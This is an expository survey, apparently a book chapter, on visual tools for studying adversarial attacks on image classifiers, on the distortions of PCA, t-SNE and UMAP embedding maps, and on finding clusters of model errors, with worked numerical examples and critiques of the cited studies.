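The second measure compares each neuron's response to clean and attacked images. The system multiplies activation by weight for many images of each kind and draws a confidence interval for each set as a band. If the two bands overlap, the gap between them is zero. Otherwise, the gap is the distance between their nearest edges, and it is negative if the attacked band is lower.

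For example, if the clean band runs from 1.2 to 1.6 and the attacked band from 0.1 to 0.4, the gap is 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, so the attack inhibits the neuron. If the bands were swapped, the gap would be +0.8 and the attack would excite it. An attacked band from 1.0 to 1.3 would overlap the clean band, so the gap would be zero even though the typical value has fallen. Li and colleagues use bands because ranking by the difference between two individual images was less stable.

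Their description leaves some doubt about what the gap measures. They define the second band by the "adversarial class", and in an example with planes and cars they describe it as showing images of the car class. If these are ordinary photographs of cars, the gap measures how the network distinguishes planes from cars, and would be the same for every attack that makes the network classify one as the other. Each class also has its own weights. A neuron with an activation of 2 contributes 1.4 to a class where its weight is 0.7, but 0.2 to a class where its weight is 0.1. Comparing these products would show a large gap even if the attack had not affected the neuron. The receptive fields provide a partial check because they depend only on activation.

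### Plane wheels and car wheels

For the main case studies, Li and colleagues ran ResNet18 on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 8,200 of them correctly. They attacked those 8,200 images with PGD, using seven steps of 2/255 and a max-norm limit of 8/255, and every attack succeeded.

The researchers selected the planes that the network labelled as cars after the attack, chose a pair of images with a large change in probability, and sorted the neurons by gap. Neuron 476, at one end of the ranking, was active over the plane's wheels and tail in the clean image but inactive in the attacked one. Neuron 214, at the other end, was inactive in the clean image and active over the wheels after the attack. Other planes showed the same pattern. For cars that the network labelled as planes after the attack, the effect on the two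 neurons was reversed.

Li and colleagues conclude that the network still detects the wheels after the attack, but through a neuron that normally detects car wheels. This explanation is more interesting than the loss of a feature, and the reversed case supports it. But the system selected the two neurons because they were at the extremes, and, as with AEVis, a search this late in the network will always find some differences. It is also uncertain whether the neurons respond to wheels. A rough outline on a picture 32 pixels wide can't separate the wheels from their surroundings, and neuron 214 may respond to cars in general and be most active near the bottom of the picture.

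The second expert proposed testing the wheel explanation by pasting a car's wheels onto a plane. If neuron 214 becomes active and the car score rises, the explanation gains support, especially if pasting in another part of the car has less effect. As a remedy, the first expert wanted to mask the wheels during further training so that the network would have to learn other features of cars.

### Why one measure misses neuron 403

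The model classified many attacked images of cats as dogs. Li and colleagues chose the pair of clean and attacked images with the smallest change and ranked the neurons by their overlap with a map of where the "cat" probability fell. Neuron 403, which ranked in the top 25, was active over the cat's face in the clean image and over its feet in the attacked one. Its activity shifted the same way for other cats, and from the feet to the face for dogs misclassified as cats. The researchers infer that the neuron detects faces in cats and feet in dogs, and that the attack shifts its activity to the feature of the wrong class.

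The band gap misses this neuron because its activation × weight hardly changes. Pooling explains how that can happen. If a neuron's grid is

(4, 0; 0, 0) before the attack and (0, 0; 0, 4) after it,

the activity has moved from the top left corner to the bottom right, but the average is 1 in both cases. The dense layer receives only the average.

If neuron 403's pooled activation stayed the same, its contributions to the "cat" and "dog" scores did not change during the attack, so it could not have changed the answer, however far its activity moved. The movement is better evidence of a change in the earlier layers.

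The system's grouping of neurons with similar receptive fields supports the same conclusion. Neuron 403 belongs to a group of 36 that together covered almost the whole cat in the clean image. In the attacked image, all 36 were active around the feet and none over the face. Such a broad shift probably comes from something these neurons share, such as their inputs, rather than from the special role of one of them.

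### A boxing ring becomes a gym

Li and colleagues also tried the system on Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, with a wider version of ResNet18. They give the number of correctly classified photographs as 19,745 in one sentence and 19,475 in the next, probably a typo that swapped two digits. The attack changed the model's label for 12,298 of them, which is 62% or 63% depending on which count is correct.

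With 365 classes, the system's table of mistakes was too large to display, so the researchers narrowed it to the ten classes with the most successful attacks and the ten labels these classes most often received. The largest group was boxing rings that the network labelled as martial arts gyms after the attack. In the first photograph they examined, the attack lowered the probability of "boxing ring" to zero and raised that of "martial arts gym" to 100%. It most inhibited neuron 470, which had been active over the ropes, and most excited neuron 29, which was active over the people in the ring. The researchers conclude that the attack hides the feature that distinguishes a boxing ring and strengthens one that boxing rings share with gyms.

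The explanation makes sense, but it is based only on successful attacks, because the system discards failed ones. The more than 7,000 failed attacks on Places365 would have made a useful comparison. If neuron 470 also stopped responding to the ropes in images that the model still labeled as boxing rings, that lost response would not be enough to explain the mistake.

### What the last layer cannot show

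A single layer is easy to survey, and the method works on any convolutional network with this common arrangement of final layers. But an analyst sees the change only after it has passed through the rest of the network, and two recent studies suggest that much of the interesting change happens earlier.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, compared clean and altered images at every layer, dividing the size of the change after each layer by its size before. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, at least one of these ratios exceeded the level normally seen with harmless alterations for 87.5% of attacked images and only 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. For an attacked image, the largest ratio made up 70% of the sum of the ratios on average. An attack's effect therefore tends to grow mostly at one layer, which can't be identified from a view of the last layer. But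 a large ratio can start from a very small change. Growth from 0.001 to 0.01 is tenfold, while growth from 0.01 to 0.05 is only fivefold but adds more than four times as much.

In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) compared 500 pairs of clean and attacked images in a 12-layer vision transformer. The model's representations of the two versions were similar in the first three layers, diverged over the next six and separated sharply in the last three. The researchers also compared the most important 2% of neurons for each version. At the peak in the later layers, 60–70% of the top neurons for the attacked image were not top neurons for the clean image. This share dropped sharply in the final layer, so an analyst who looked only there would underestimate how much the attack had changed.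 The exact figures may not apply to ResNet18 because it has a different design. The researchers also built a defence that weakens such neurons in earlier layers. It reached 77.8% accuracy on attacked images, so the early changes matter to the result.

*ChannelExplorer* (2025) is an interactive tool that lets an analyst start at one layer and move to neighbouring layers until the activations stop looking reasonable. The analyst has to decide what counts as reasonable. The tool compares groups of images, such as classes.

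### Changing the scene and watching the neurons

These systems all start from precomputed attacks, whereas Perturber, a web tool described in *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021), lets users alter the input themselves. The input is a live 3D scene with an object such as a dog or a fire truck. More than 20 controls change the camera angle, lighting, background, texture and shape, and activation maps and predictions update as the user moves a slider. The classifier is InceptionV1, the same network that Bluff displays.

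Users can also run PGD on the current scene. Its first step takes about ten seconds, which is too slow for live use, so the tool stores the computed change and lets the user fade it in gradually. In one example, the attack aimed to make the network classify a fire truck as a badger. As the user strengthened the attack, some neurons that respond to cats became more active, but they hardly changed in a second copy of the network that Sietzen and colleagues had trained on attacked images. The probability of "fire engine" still fell in both, to 0.1% in the standard network and 6% in the other.

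Direct control lets the user change the background and nothing else, whereas in a collection of photographs, dogs on grass may also differ from dogs on streets in pose or breed. When Sietzen and colleagues removed the dog's texture, the standard network labelled the smooth dog model a piggy bank. The network trained on attacked images labelled it a Siberian husky, which is still a breed of dog.

The most useful finding came from sessions with five machine learning researchers. Three noticed that the network trained to resist attacks was surprisingly sensitive to rotation or zooming, and two noticed that it was sensitive to the background. These were only hypotheses, because some of the five were co-authors and all of them were looking at a few artificial scenes. Sietzen and colleagues tested them on another network, ResNet50. On natural photographs with misleading backgrounds, the standard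 version classified 22.3% correctly and the attack-resistant version 12.3%, barely better than the 11.1% expected from random guessing. In a separate test with rotated 3D objects, the attack-resistant version's scores also fluctuated more than the standard version's for three of the four objects.

The background result is strong evidence that resistance to tiny pixel changes doesn't carry over to other changes, but weaker evidence that the training caused the sensitivity to backgrounds. Such training can lower accuracy on ordinary images, which may account for part of the ten-point difference.

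Most of the researchers' insights came from the predictions rather than the neurons. Sietzen and colleagues acknowledge that it can take a long time to find a neuron that reacts strongly to a given change, because the network has thousands of neurons and the tool offers only preselected groups. A ranking like that of Li and colleagues would be a natural addition, particularly if it covered several layers.

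Among newer tools that build on this idea, *VisMoDAl* (2025) supports the study of corrupted images in models that combine vision and language. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an AI agent to run experiments, editing images through text instructions and recording how a classifier's score changes.

Other tools let the user alter the model's internal representation instead of the picture. *Show and Tell* (2025) lets a user mark part of an image, turn a concept up or down there and rerun the final classification layer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) offers public demonstrations for vision transformers. The user changes a feature extracted by a sparse autoencoder, and the system converts the result back into activations and runs the rest of the model.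 Changing features for a bird's markings altered the predicted species in the way the researchers expected. Neurons 214 and 470 still need this kind of test.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches, though without a live interface. They used an image editor to change traffic lights and stop signs in road scenes, keeping the car's past motion and intended route fixed, and found internal features that responded consistently. Directly changing individual features then altered the planned braking and steering in predictable ways. They also varied the route and past motion for 9,000 images. The image accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features by itself and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two thirds came from the route and motion alone, which an analyst looking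 only at the images would have missed.

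## Projecting embeddings into two dimensions, and what this distorts

An embedding map shows thousands of inputs at once, which a developer needs in order to find groups of errors and which a ranking of neurons can't provide, but the map is not fully accurate. The most common projections, PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, lose different information. For example, a wide gap between two clusters can mean very little on a t-SNE map, even though it can mean a lot on a PCA map.

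### PCA keeps the directions with the most variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most. Let xᵢ be the embedding of input i and x̄ the average of all n embeddings. PCA chooses the vector u of length 1 that maximises

(1/n) Σᵢ (u · (xᵢ − x̄))²,

which is the variance of the embeddings along u. It then finds the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to the first. An input's coordinates along these two directions give its position on the map. The main setting is whether to rescale the dimensions beforehand, because a dimension with large numbers otherwise dominates the result.

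Since PCA leaves out all but two directions, it can shorten distances but never lengthen them. Any two dots are at least as far apart in the original space as they are on the map, and dots that look close together may be far apart in a direction that the map omits.

The direction that PCA discards may be the one a developer needs. Suppose a model represents each of eight images with three numbers. The four images it labels correctly have the embeddings (±10, ±5, −1), one for each combination of signs, and the four it gets wrong have (±10, ±5, +1). The variances of the three dimensions are 100, 25 and 1. PCA keeps the first two, which account for 125/126, or 99.2%, of the total variance. In the two-dimensional plot, every error lies on top of a correct answer, although the sign of the third number separates the two groups.

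A method that preserves neighbours would do no better here, because each error's nearest neighbour is a correct answer at a distance of 2, while the closest other error is 10 away. A probe, a small classifier trained on the embeddings, would easily separate the two groups. A model's embeddings may therefore distinguish errors from correct answers even when a map shows no cluster of errors.

### t-SNE keeps neighbours together

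PCA gives most weight to large distances. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced a method that concentrates on small ones. For each input i, t-SNE converts the distances to all other inputs into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where k runs over every input except i. Near points get a high probability and distant ones almost none. The width σᵢ controls how fast the probability falls with distance. Users don't set it directly. They choose a *perplexity*, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and t-SNE finds the width that produces it. The perplexity is 2 to the power H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i).

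For example, if an input has three others at distances 1, 2 and 3 and its width is 1, the probabilities are about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The perplexity is 1.7, so the input has somewhat fewer than two effective neighbours.

t-SNE then combines the two directions into one number for each pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n. For the positions y on the map, it computes a matching number

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹,

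where the sum covers all pairs of different points. Starting from random positions, it moves the dots in small steps to minimise the mismatch

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

The two kinds of error affect this sum differently. If the map draws a pair of close neighbours (p = 0.1) far apart (q = 0.01), that pair adds 0.23 to the total. If it draws a distant pair (p = 0.01) close together (q = 0.1), that pair adds −0.02. The second error is penalised only indirectly, because the q values must sum to 1 and a higher q for this pair leaves less for the others.

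The formula for q falls more slowly with distance than the one for p because a plane has too little room for points that are moderately far apart. In an evenly filled ten-dimensional ball, only one point in 1,024 lies within half the radius of the centre, compared with one in four in a flat disc. Most points in the ball are therefore moderately far from the centre, and a faithful map would have to squeeze them into a thin ring. The slower fall lets them spread out. A value of 0.1 corresponds to a map distance of 3 under 1/(1 + d²), but only about 1.5 under exp(−d²), which t-SNE's predecessor used. This spreading also opens gaps between clusters.

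Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical perplexity values. They also used *early exaggeration*, multiplying every pᵢⱼ by 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps. This pulls neighbours into tight groups that can still move past each other.

On 6,000 images of handwritten digits, t-SNE separated the ten digits almost perfectly, while the three other methods shown for comparison left large overlaps. A classifier that gives each image the label of its nearest neighbor had an error rate of 5.13% on a map made with a variant of t-SNE for large datasets, compared with 5.75% on the original 784 pixel values.

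### UMAP starts from a graph

UMAP, introduced in 2018, first links each embedding to its k nearest neighbours. It then arranges the points on the map so that their links match those in the original space, as Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*. It measures the mismatch with a cross-entropy, which penalises separating linked points and placing unlinked points together.

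The number of neighbours, k, plays much the same role as perplexity. A small k brings out fine local detail, and a large one gives more weight to the overall layout. The minimum distance setting controls how tightly dots can pack together, so it can make the same clusters look compact or diffuse.

### Why no flat map can be accurate

At most three points on a plane can all be the same distance apart. Each additional point requires another dimension, so ten equidistant embeddings need nine dimensions. Any two-dimensional projection of them will place some pairs closer together than others, and may show a centre, an edge or a cluster that does not exist.

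This example is somewhat realistic, because distances between points tend to become more equal as the number of dimensions grows. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) started with 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%. Different changes led t-SNE to produce strikingly different maps, and UMAP was also very unstable.

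In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) prove a general limit on these projections. They treat a dataset as a graph that links each pair of neighbouring points, and ask how many dimensions are needed to keep linked points close and unlinked points apart. For nearly all graphs, that number grows with the number of points, so two or three dimensions are not enough when there are many points. The proof doesn't show how distorted a particular map is, because most possible graphs are random and a trained model's embeddings are much more orderly. But a similar limit applies to typical graphs with clear clusters.

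### Clusters that look stronger than they are

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the data. An analyst needs the reverse, that clusters on the map are well separated in the data, but Bergam and colleagues proved that they need not be.

The argument depends on t-SNE producing the same map when every squared distance grows by the same amount C. Each term in the formula for p(j|i) then shrinks by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels because it is in both the numerator and the denominator.

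If a dataset has two clusters, with points 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart across clusters, the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to both gives 1,001 and 1,009, which are distances of about 31.64 and 31.76. The distance across clusters was three times the distance within them, and now it is only 0.4% larger. t-SNE still draws the same two separate clusters, but the *silhouette score*, a common measure of separation, falls from 0.67 to 0.004. This score compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other one.

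Bergam and colleagues used real measurements of 2,638 cells to construct a second dataset with much weaker clusters but an essentially identical t-SNE map. UMAP's maps of the two datasets were also much alike, except that the clusters were in different positions. The order of each point's neighbours was the same in both datasets, so the maps were no less accurate about which points were near each other, but they didn't show how much nearer some were than others.

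### What an analyst can safely read from a map

Neighbourhoods are the most reliable part of a t-SNE or UMAP map because both methods are designed to preserve them. A group of dots is a reasonable sign that the inputs share neighbours. Individual neighbours can still be wrong, so an analyst should use the original space to check any pair that matters.

The size of a cluster in a t-SNE plot means very little. t-SNE chooses a separate Gaussian width for each point so that every point has the same effective number of neighbours. If one isolated cluster is ten times as spread out as another but otherwise identical, its widths are ten times as large and its neighbour probabilities are the same, so the two clusters will look about equally big. A developer who concludes from a compact cluster that the model treats those images as nearly identical may be wrong.

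Distances between clusters are also unreliable. Once two clusters are far enough apart, the probabilities between their points are close to zero, so the method can barely distinguish a large distance from an enormous one. If the "truck" cluster lies between "car" and "ship", the model's embeddings of trucks aren't necessarily closer to those of ships than its embeddings of cars are. PCA is better suited to such comparisons, as is multidimensional scaling (MDS), which matches the distances themselves as closely as possible, but both can only show distances that fit into two dimensions.

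Empty space is also easy to overinterpret. A gap on a t-SNE map may come from t-SNE's slow-falling similarity formula or from early exaggeration, and its width doesn't measure how different the points on either side are. The gap may not correspond to a region of the embedding space without data, because most locations on the map don't correspond to any particular embedding.

Researchers disagree about whether t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding outliers. Jeon and colleagues say they are, citing a user study in which people found outliers best with those two methods. Bergam and colleagues say t-SNE is unsuitable. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. This happens because t-SNE gives every point a minimum total share of neighbours, however remote the point is, which pulls it toward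 the others. Both positions can be right if the user study involved dots that were slightly outside a cluster. The second result is more worrying for debugging, because an extremely unusual input may look like an ordinary member of a group. Measuring the input's distance to its nearest neighbours in the original space avoids this problem.

Running the projection several times helps expose some of these errors, but a stable result can still be wrong. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters and outliers change from run to run on some datasets, while on others the maps are extremely stable even though they fit noise. It also discusses a US project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers, which drew criticism for a UMAP map coloured by self-reported race. The map's apparently well-defined clusters were an artefact of the method.

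### Measuring false neighbours

*Trustworthiness* measures how far a map's neighbours are from being true neighbours. For each point i, take its k nearest neighbours on the map and pick out the false ones, those not among its k nearest in the original space. Let r(i, j) be the rank of a false neighbour j in the original space, so that r = 4 for the fourth-nearest point. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) gives the formula

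T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × Σ (r(i, j) − k),

where the sum covers all false neighbours of all n points. A false neighbour that was only just outside the true neighbourhood costs little, and one from far away costs more.

With six points and k = 1, the fraction in front of the sum is 2 / (6 × 1 × 8) = 1/24. Suppose five of the points have the correct nearest neighbour on the map, but the sixth point's nearest neighbour on the map is its fourth-nearest in the original space. The sum is 4 − 1 = 3, and the trustworthiness is 1 − 3/24 = 0.875.

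Five of the six neighbours (83%) are right in this case, so the 87.5% score is not the share of neighbours that are right. The score would be 0 if every point's neighbour on the map were really the farthest of the other five points, and about 0.5 on average if the neighbours were random. A trustworthiness of 0.6 is therefore poor.

A companion measure, *continuity*, counts the opposite mistake, where the map moves true neighbours apart. If the sixth point's real nearest neighbour is second-nearest on the map, the continuity is 1 − 1/24, or 0.958. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) describes versions of both measures for whole clusters, called steadiness and cohesiveness. It also notes that such scores normally apply to one fixed dataset and one map, so they don't show whether a slight change to the data would produce a different result.

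A high score also doesn't guarantee that the map shows what an analyst is looking for. The PCA map of the eight images hides every error behind a correct answer, yet it has a perfect trustworthiness of 1 for k = 1, because the closest image to each one on the map is also its nearest neighbour in the original embedding space.

### How often analysts misuse these maps

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 visual analytics papers that used projections. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. They sorted the papers' uses into seven tasks and checked whether each projection suited its task. They considered t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for judging distances between points, distances between clusters, cluster density or the separation of labelled classes.

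Authors usually chose a suitable projection for the first three tasks. They did so much less often for the other four, where they often used t-SNE or UMAP anyway. UMAP had the highest proportion of unsuitable uses, but about half the uses of PCA and MDS were unsuitable too. In 44% of the papers, the authors gave no reason for their choice. The pattern persisted in papers published after well-known guides to t-SNE (2016) and UMAP (2019) had warned about these mistakes.

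The review measures how often authors risked a false conclusion, but it can't show how often they reached one. Some may have noticed a pattern on an unsuitable map and then confirmed it in another way. Jeon and colleagues judged suitability mainly by the name of the method, because hardly any papers reported their settings. The researchers' treatment of outliers is also open to dispute. The figures shouldn't be applied to other fields either. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business used PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP, though they too used maps in ways that may lead to spurious interpretations.

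Interviews with 12 practitioners suggest why the problem persists. Three used UMAP because they thought reviewers might criticise an alternative. Eight adjusted the settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or looked good, and four of the 12 did this without understanding what the settings did. Van der Maaten and Hinton considered it fairly harmless to choose the best of several maps, since the purpose is to see structure in the data at hand. That argument is weaker when "best" means the map with the clearest clusters and the analyst then presents those clusters as a finding.

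More warnings are unlikely to help much. In *Unveiling High Dimensional Backstage*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues reviewed 133 papers that already address the unreliability of such maps. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* recommends choosing a projection to suit the task, tuning its settings against a quality measure instead of by eye, and marking badly placed points on the map. In the six-point example, one point accounts for the whole loss of 0.125. Colouring that point would show the analyst which neighbourhood to distrust, which the overall score does not show.

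Other remedies change the map itself. The densMAP method modifies UMAP to preserve the density of clusters. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* explores taking the median of many maps and slightly changing the data before each run so that patterns due to noise are less likely to remain.

The simplest safeguard is to look up a point's neighbours in the original embeddings. Some tools that draw these maps, such as *Embedding Atlas* by Ren, Hohman and colleagues (2025), include a nearest-neighbour search, but users should confirm that it searches the embeddings and not the map. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises analysts to use experiments to validate anything they learn from UMAP.

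### Attacks on the map

An attacker can also distort a projection deliberately. Ordinary t-SNE and UMAP arrange a fixed set of points and provide no formula for placing a new one. Parametric UMAP trains a neural network to turn an embedding into a position, which is convenient when new data keep arriving but makes the projection vulnerable to the same kinds of attack as a classifier.

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Aided Visualizations* (Fujiwara, Kucher and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates attacks on a two-dimensional map of 178 wines from three grape varieties, with 13 measurements per wine. In the first attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the resulting map. The attacker changes each measurement slightly, notes which change moves the wine's dot most, and then changes that measurement by a large amount. By raising one wine's level of flavanoids, a group of plant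 compounds, the researchers moved it from its own variety's cluster into another. A smaller increase put it in the third cluster. The altered value was far beyond that of any real wine, but the dot did not look like an outlier.

A better-informed attacker, who can observe many inputs and their positions, trains a substitute network to imitate the projection and uses its gradients to find an input that lands at a chosen spot. These inputs also landed close to that spot on the real map, even when the researchers changed only two of the 13 measurements. With enough such inputs, an attacker could cover an existing cluster with false members. A single input placed very far away would make the software rescale the axes and squash everything else into a corner.

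Fujiwara and colleagues suspect that the attacks work because the network behaves almost linearly, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples. But the changes to the wines were not small, so the attacks are better described as demonstrations that the display can mislead than as adversarial examples in the strict sense. An attacker targeting a map of a classifier's embeddings would usually control only the pixels, so the attack would have to work through the classifier as well as the projection. This is harder but possible in principle, because both are neural networks and gradients can pass through them.

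Ordinary t-SNE has a different weakness, in that a single added point can hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues generated 400 points in two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed the clusters clearly. They then added one point at the average of all the others, and the clusters disappeared from the map. With so many dimensions, most points are closer to the centre than to each other, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the dataset and t-SNE pulled everything toward it. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point.

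The effect also occurs with a language model's embeddings. Bergam and colleagues used RoBERTa to embed 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 specially constructed points halved the silhouette score of the topics on the t-SNE map, but adding 1,100 distant outliers did not weaken the clusters.

A second view can expose both kinds of manipulation. A PCA plot of the 401 points clearly shows the added one at the centre, and a histogram of flavanoids clearly shows the altered wine. Fujiwara and colleagues recommend showing such views side by side, although they note that this gives analysts more to watch, which is a particular problem when monitoring data in real time.

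## Finding groups of model errors on an embedding map

Developers use an embedding map to describe the inputs on which a model fails, such as "cars in snow", so that they can check the description and act on it. The clusters on the map are only candidates, because some result from the projection and others from chance. Developers spend much of a debugging session ruling these out.

### Debugging a car detector

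*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for examining models that find objects in photographs and draw boxes around them. Six engineers who work on driver assistance, none of whom had seen the tool before, tried it, and three of them examined a car detector. On the validation photographs, the detector had found 752 cars, missed 209 and drawn 186 wrong boxes. Its *precision*, the share of its boxes that were right, was therefore 752/938, or 80%. Its *recall*, the share of real cars it found, was 752/961, or 78%.

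A developer has to choose embeddings before drawing a map. Yan and colleagues used embeddings from BLIP-2, a general model of images and text, instead of the obvious choice, a late layer of the model under test. They embedded each detection twice, once by itself and once with its surroundings, and joined the two embeddings. In one photograph, the detector had mistaken three barrels for a car, and the wider view showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar.

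*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that, for image classifiers with known weak spots, general-purpose embeddings located those spots better than the classifier's own last layer, by nearly 15 percentage points on the paper's measure. This is probably because the last layer keeps what helps to tell the classes apart and loses much of the rest, such as the weather in a photo. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a feature that merely tends to accompany a class, presumably because its activations then had to represent that feature. But a map made with an outside model shows how that model groups the images, so it can show where the detector fails without showing why.

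VISLIX runs UMAP twice, reducing the embeddings to ten dimensions for a clustering algorithm and to two for the display. The algorithm groups errors in dense regions and ignores isolated ones. It found 13 clusters for the car detector.

The display shows only the errors, which makes clusters easy to see but hides the error rate. Suppose a model gets 5% of 1,000 street scenes wrong and 30% of 100 airport scenes. The map will show 50 street errors and 30 airport errors, so the street cluster will be bigger even though the model has a higher error rate on airports. Plotting every input, with the errors in a second colour, avoids this. VISLIX instead counts the correct detections near each cluster in the embedding space and uses them to estimate the cluster's precision and recall.

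Next, the developer selects a dense region and looks at its examples. One cluster contained airport scenes, where the detector had mistaken trucks and aeroplanes for cars. An engineer examining a second model, which detects people, noticed a dense patch that the algorithm had not marked as a cluster. He selected it with the mouse and found many pictures of people with horses. The detector's precision there was 32%, compared with about 61% overall.

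A region drawn by hand on the flat map needs a further check, because some points that are close together on the map may be far apart in the original embeddings. The developer can take several errors from the region, look up the 50 nearest inputs to each in the original embeddings, and count the errors among them. If a model with an overall error rate of 5% gets 15 of the 50 wrong for most of the errors checked, the cluster exists in the embedding space as well as on the map.

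The developer then has to identify what the examples have in common, and the model may not be the cause of the errors. In the airport cluster, one engineer found cars that the detector had boxed correctly but the human labeller had missed. Such a cluster needs better labels, and retraining on the existing ones could make the model worse.

The last step is to test the named property. One engineer suspected that snow was a problem, typed a query about cars in snowy weather, and adjusted the results until they covered five wrong boxes and eight missed cars. VISLIX gave this group a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies that it counted only three correct detections (3/8 and 3/11). But the query searched only the errors, and VISLIX counted a correctly detected car only if its embedding was very close to one of them. Snowy photographs that the detector handled well could easily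 have been left out, so the low scores are much weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they appear to be. A proper test would collect photographs of cars in snow without regard to the detector's answers and measure the detector's accuracy on them.

### How many bad clusters to expect by luck

Even a perfectly accurate map will show some clusters with high error rates. Suppose a model gets 5% of its inputs wrong, entirely at random, and a developer examines a cluster of 40. On average it will contain two errors. The probability of exactly k errors is

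C(40, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁴⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of 40. Adding this up for k from 0 to 5 gives 98.6%, so the probability of six or more errors is about 1.4%. A cluster like that has an error rate of at least 15%, three times the average, and looks like a discovery. But a map with 100 such clusters will contain one or two of them by luck, and the chance of at least one is about 75%.

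A developer who draws regions by hand effectively searches through many more than 100 regions, because they can fit the boundary to the errors. They can then nearly always find something that the selected examples have in common.

Fresh data solves this problem because the developer tests a single description chosen in advance. If the cluster was due to luck, 40 new inputs that fit the description will contain two errors on average, and six or more only 1.4% of the time. But if the group's true error rate is 15%, 40 inputs will contain six or more errors only 57% of the time, so the developer may abandon a real finding. The two cases are hard to confuse with 200 new inputs, where the expected counts are 10 errors if the cluster was due to luck and 30 if the true rate is 15%.

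The simplest way to get fresh data is to set aside half of the test set before anyone opens the map. The person who decides which of these images count as "snow" should not see the model's answers, because knowing where the errors are could influence borderline decisions.

Repairs need the same precaution. Yan and colleagues trained the person detector further on images that resembled eight of the clusters the engineers had saved. Its average precision, a standard overall score for detectors, rose from 75.4% to between 78.5% and 78.8%. The same amount of extra training on the original data lowered it to 72.7%, so the choice of images probably mattered. But the researchers seem to have measured the improvement on the same photographs that revealed the clusters, so some of the gain may not carry over to new ones.

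### Tools for drawing and exploring the maps

Several general-purpose tools support the earlier steps of this workflow. One is *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016), a web application that became part of TensorFlow. In interviews for the paper, Google employees said they wanted to inspect the neighbours of individual points. For example, an engineer with song embeddings might check that "Stairway to Heaven" is close to "Whole Lotta Love" and not to "Let It Go". Clicking a point lists its nearest neighbours and their distances. The user can also run PCA or t-SNE on a selected group of points alone, which may reveal structure that the rest of the data had obscured.

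Users can also define their own axes by entering two text searches. The application averages the embeddings of the points that match each search, and the line between the two averages becomes an axis of the map. In a collection of phrases from emails, this revealed a surprisingly regular relationship between phrases that end in full stops and those that end in exclamation marks.

For debugging, the searches could be "error" and "correct", if the points carry those labels. In the eight-image example where PCA hid the errors, the axis between the two averages is the dimension that PCA discarded, so projecting onto it would separate the errors from the correct answers.

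With many dimensions, though, such an axis will separate almost any two groups. Suppose 1,000 inputs have embeddings of 512 random numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the 50 errors are a random selection. The distance between the two averages will be about

√(512 × (1/50 + 1/950)) ≈ 3.3.

The errors and the correct answers will therefore lie 3.3 standard deviations apart on average along the axis, even though there is no real difference between them. Real embeddings are less random than this, so the effect is smaller, but it is still necessary to fix the axis first and then plot new inputs along it.

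Users of *Embedding Projector* have to work out for themselves what each region of the map contains. *WizMap* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) automates some of this with labels that change as the user zooms, like place names on an online map. It divides the map into four squares, divides each of those into four, and so on. For text, it labels each square with words that are common inside it and rare in other squares, adding together the word counts of smaller squares to label the larger ones. For other data, it shows the examples closest to the centre. Preparing labels at three zoom levels for 1.8 million texts took about 55 seconds on a laptop, and the browser can display 3.6 million points.

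The labels depend on where the squares fall, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to the size of the squares. Each label also describes everything in its square, not just the errors, so a square labelled "snow" may have an ordinary error rate.

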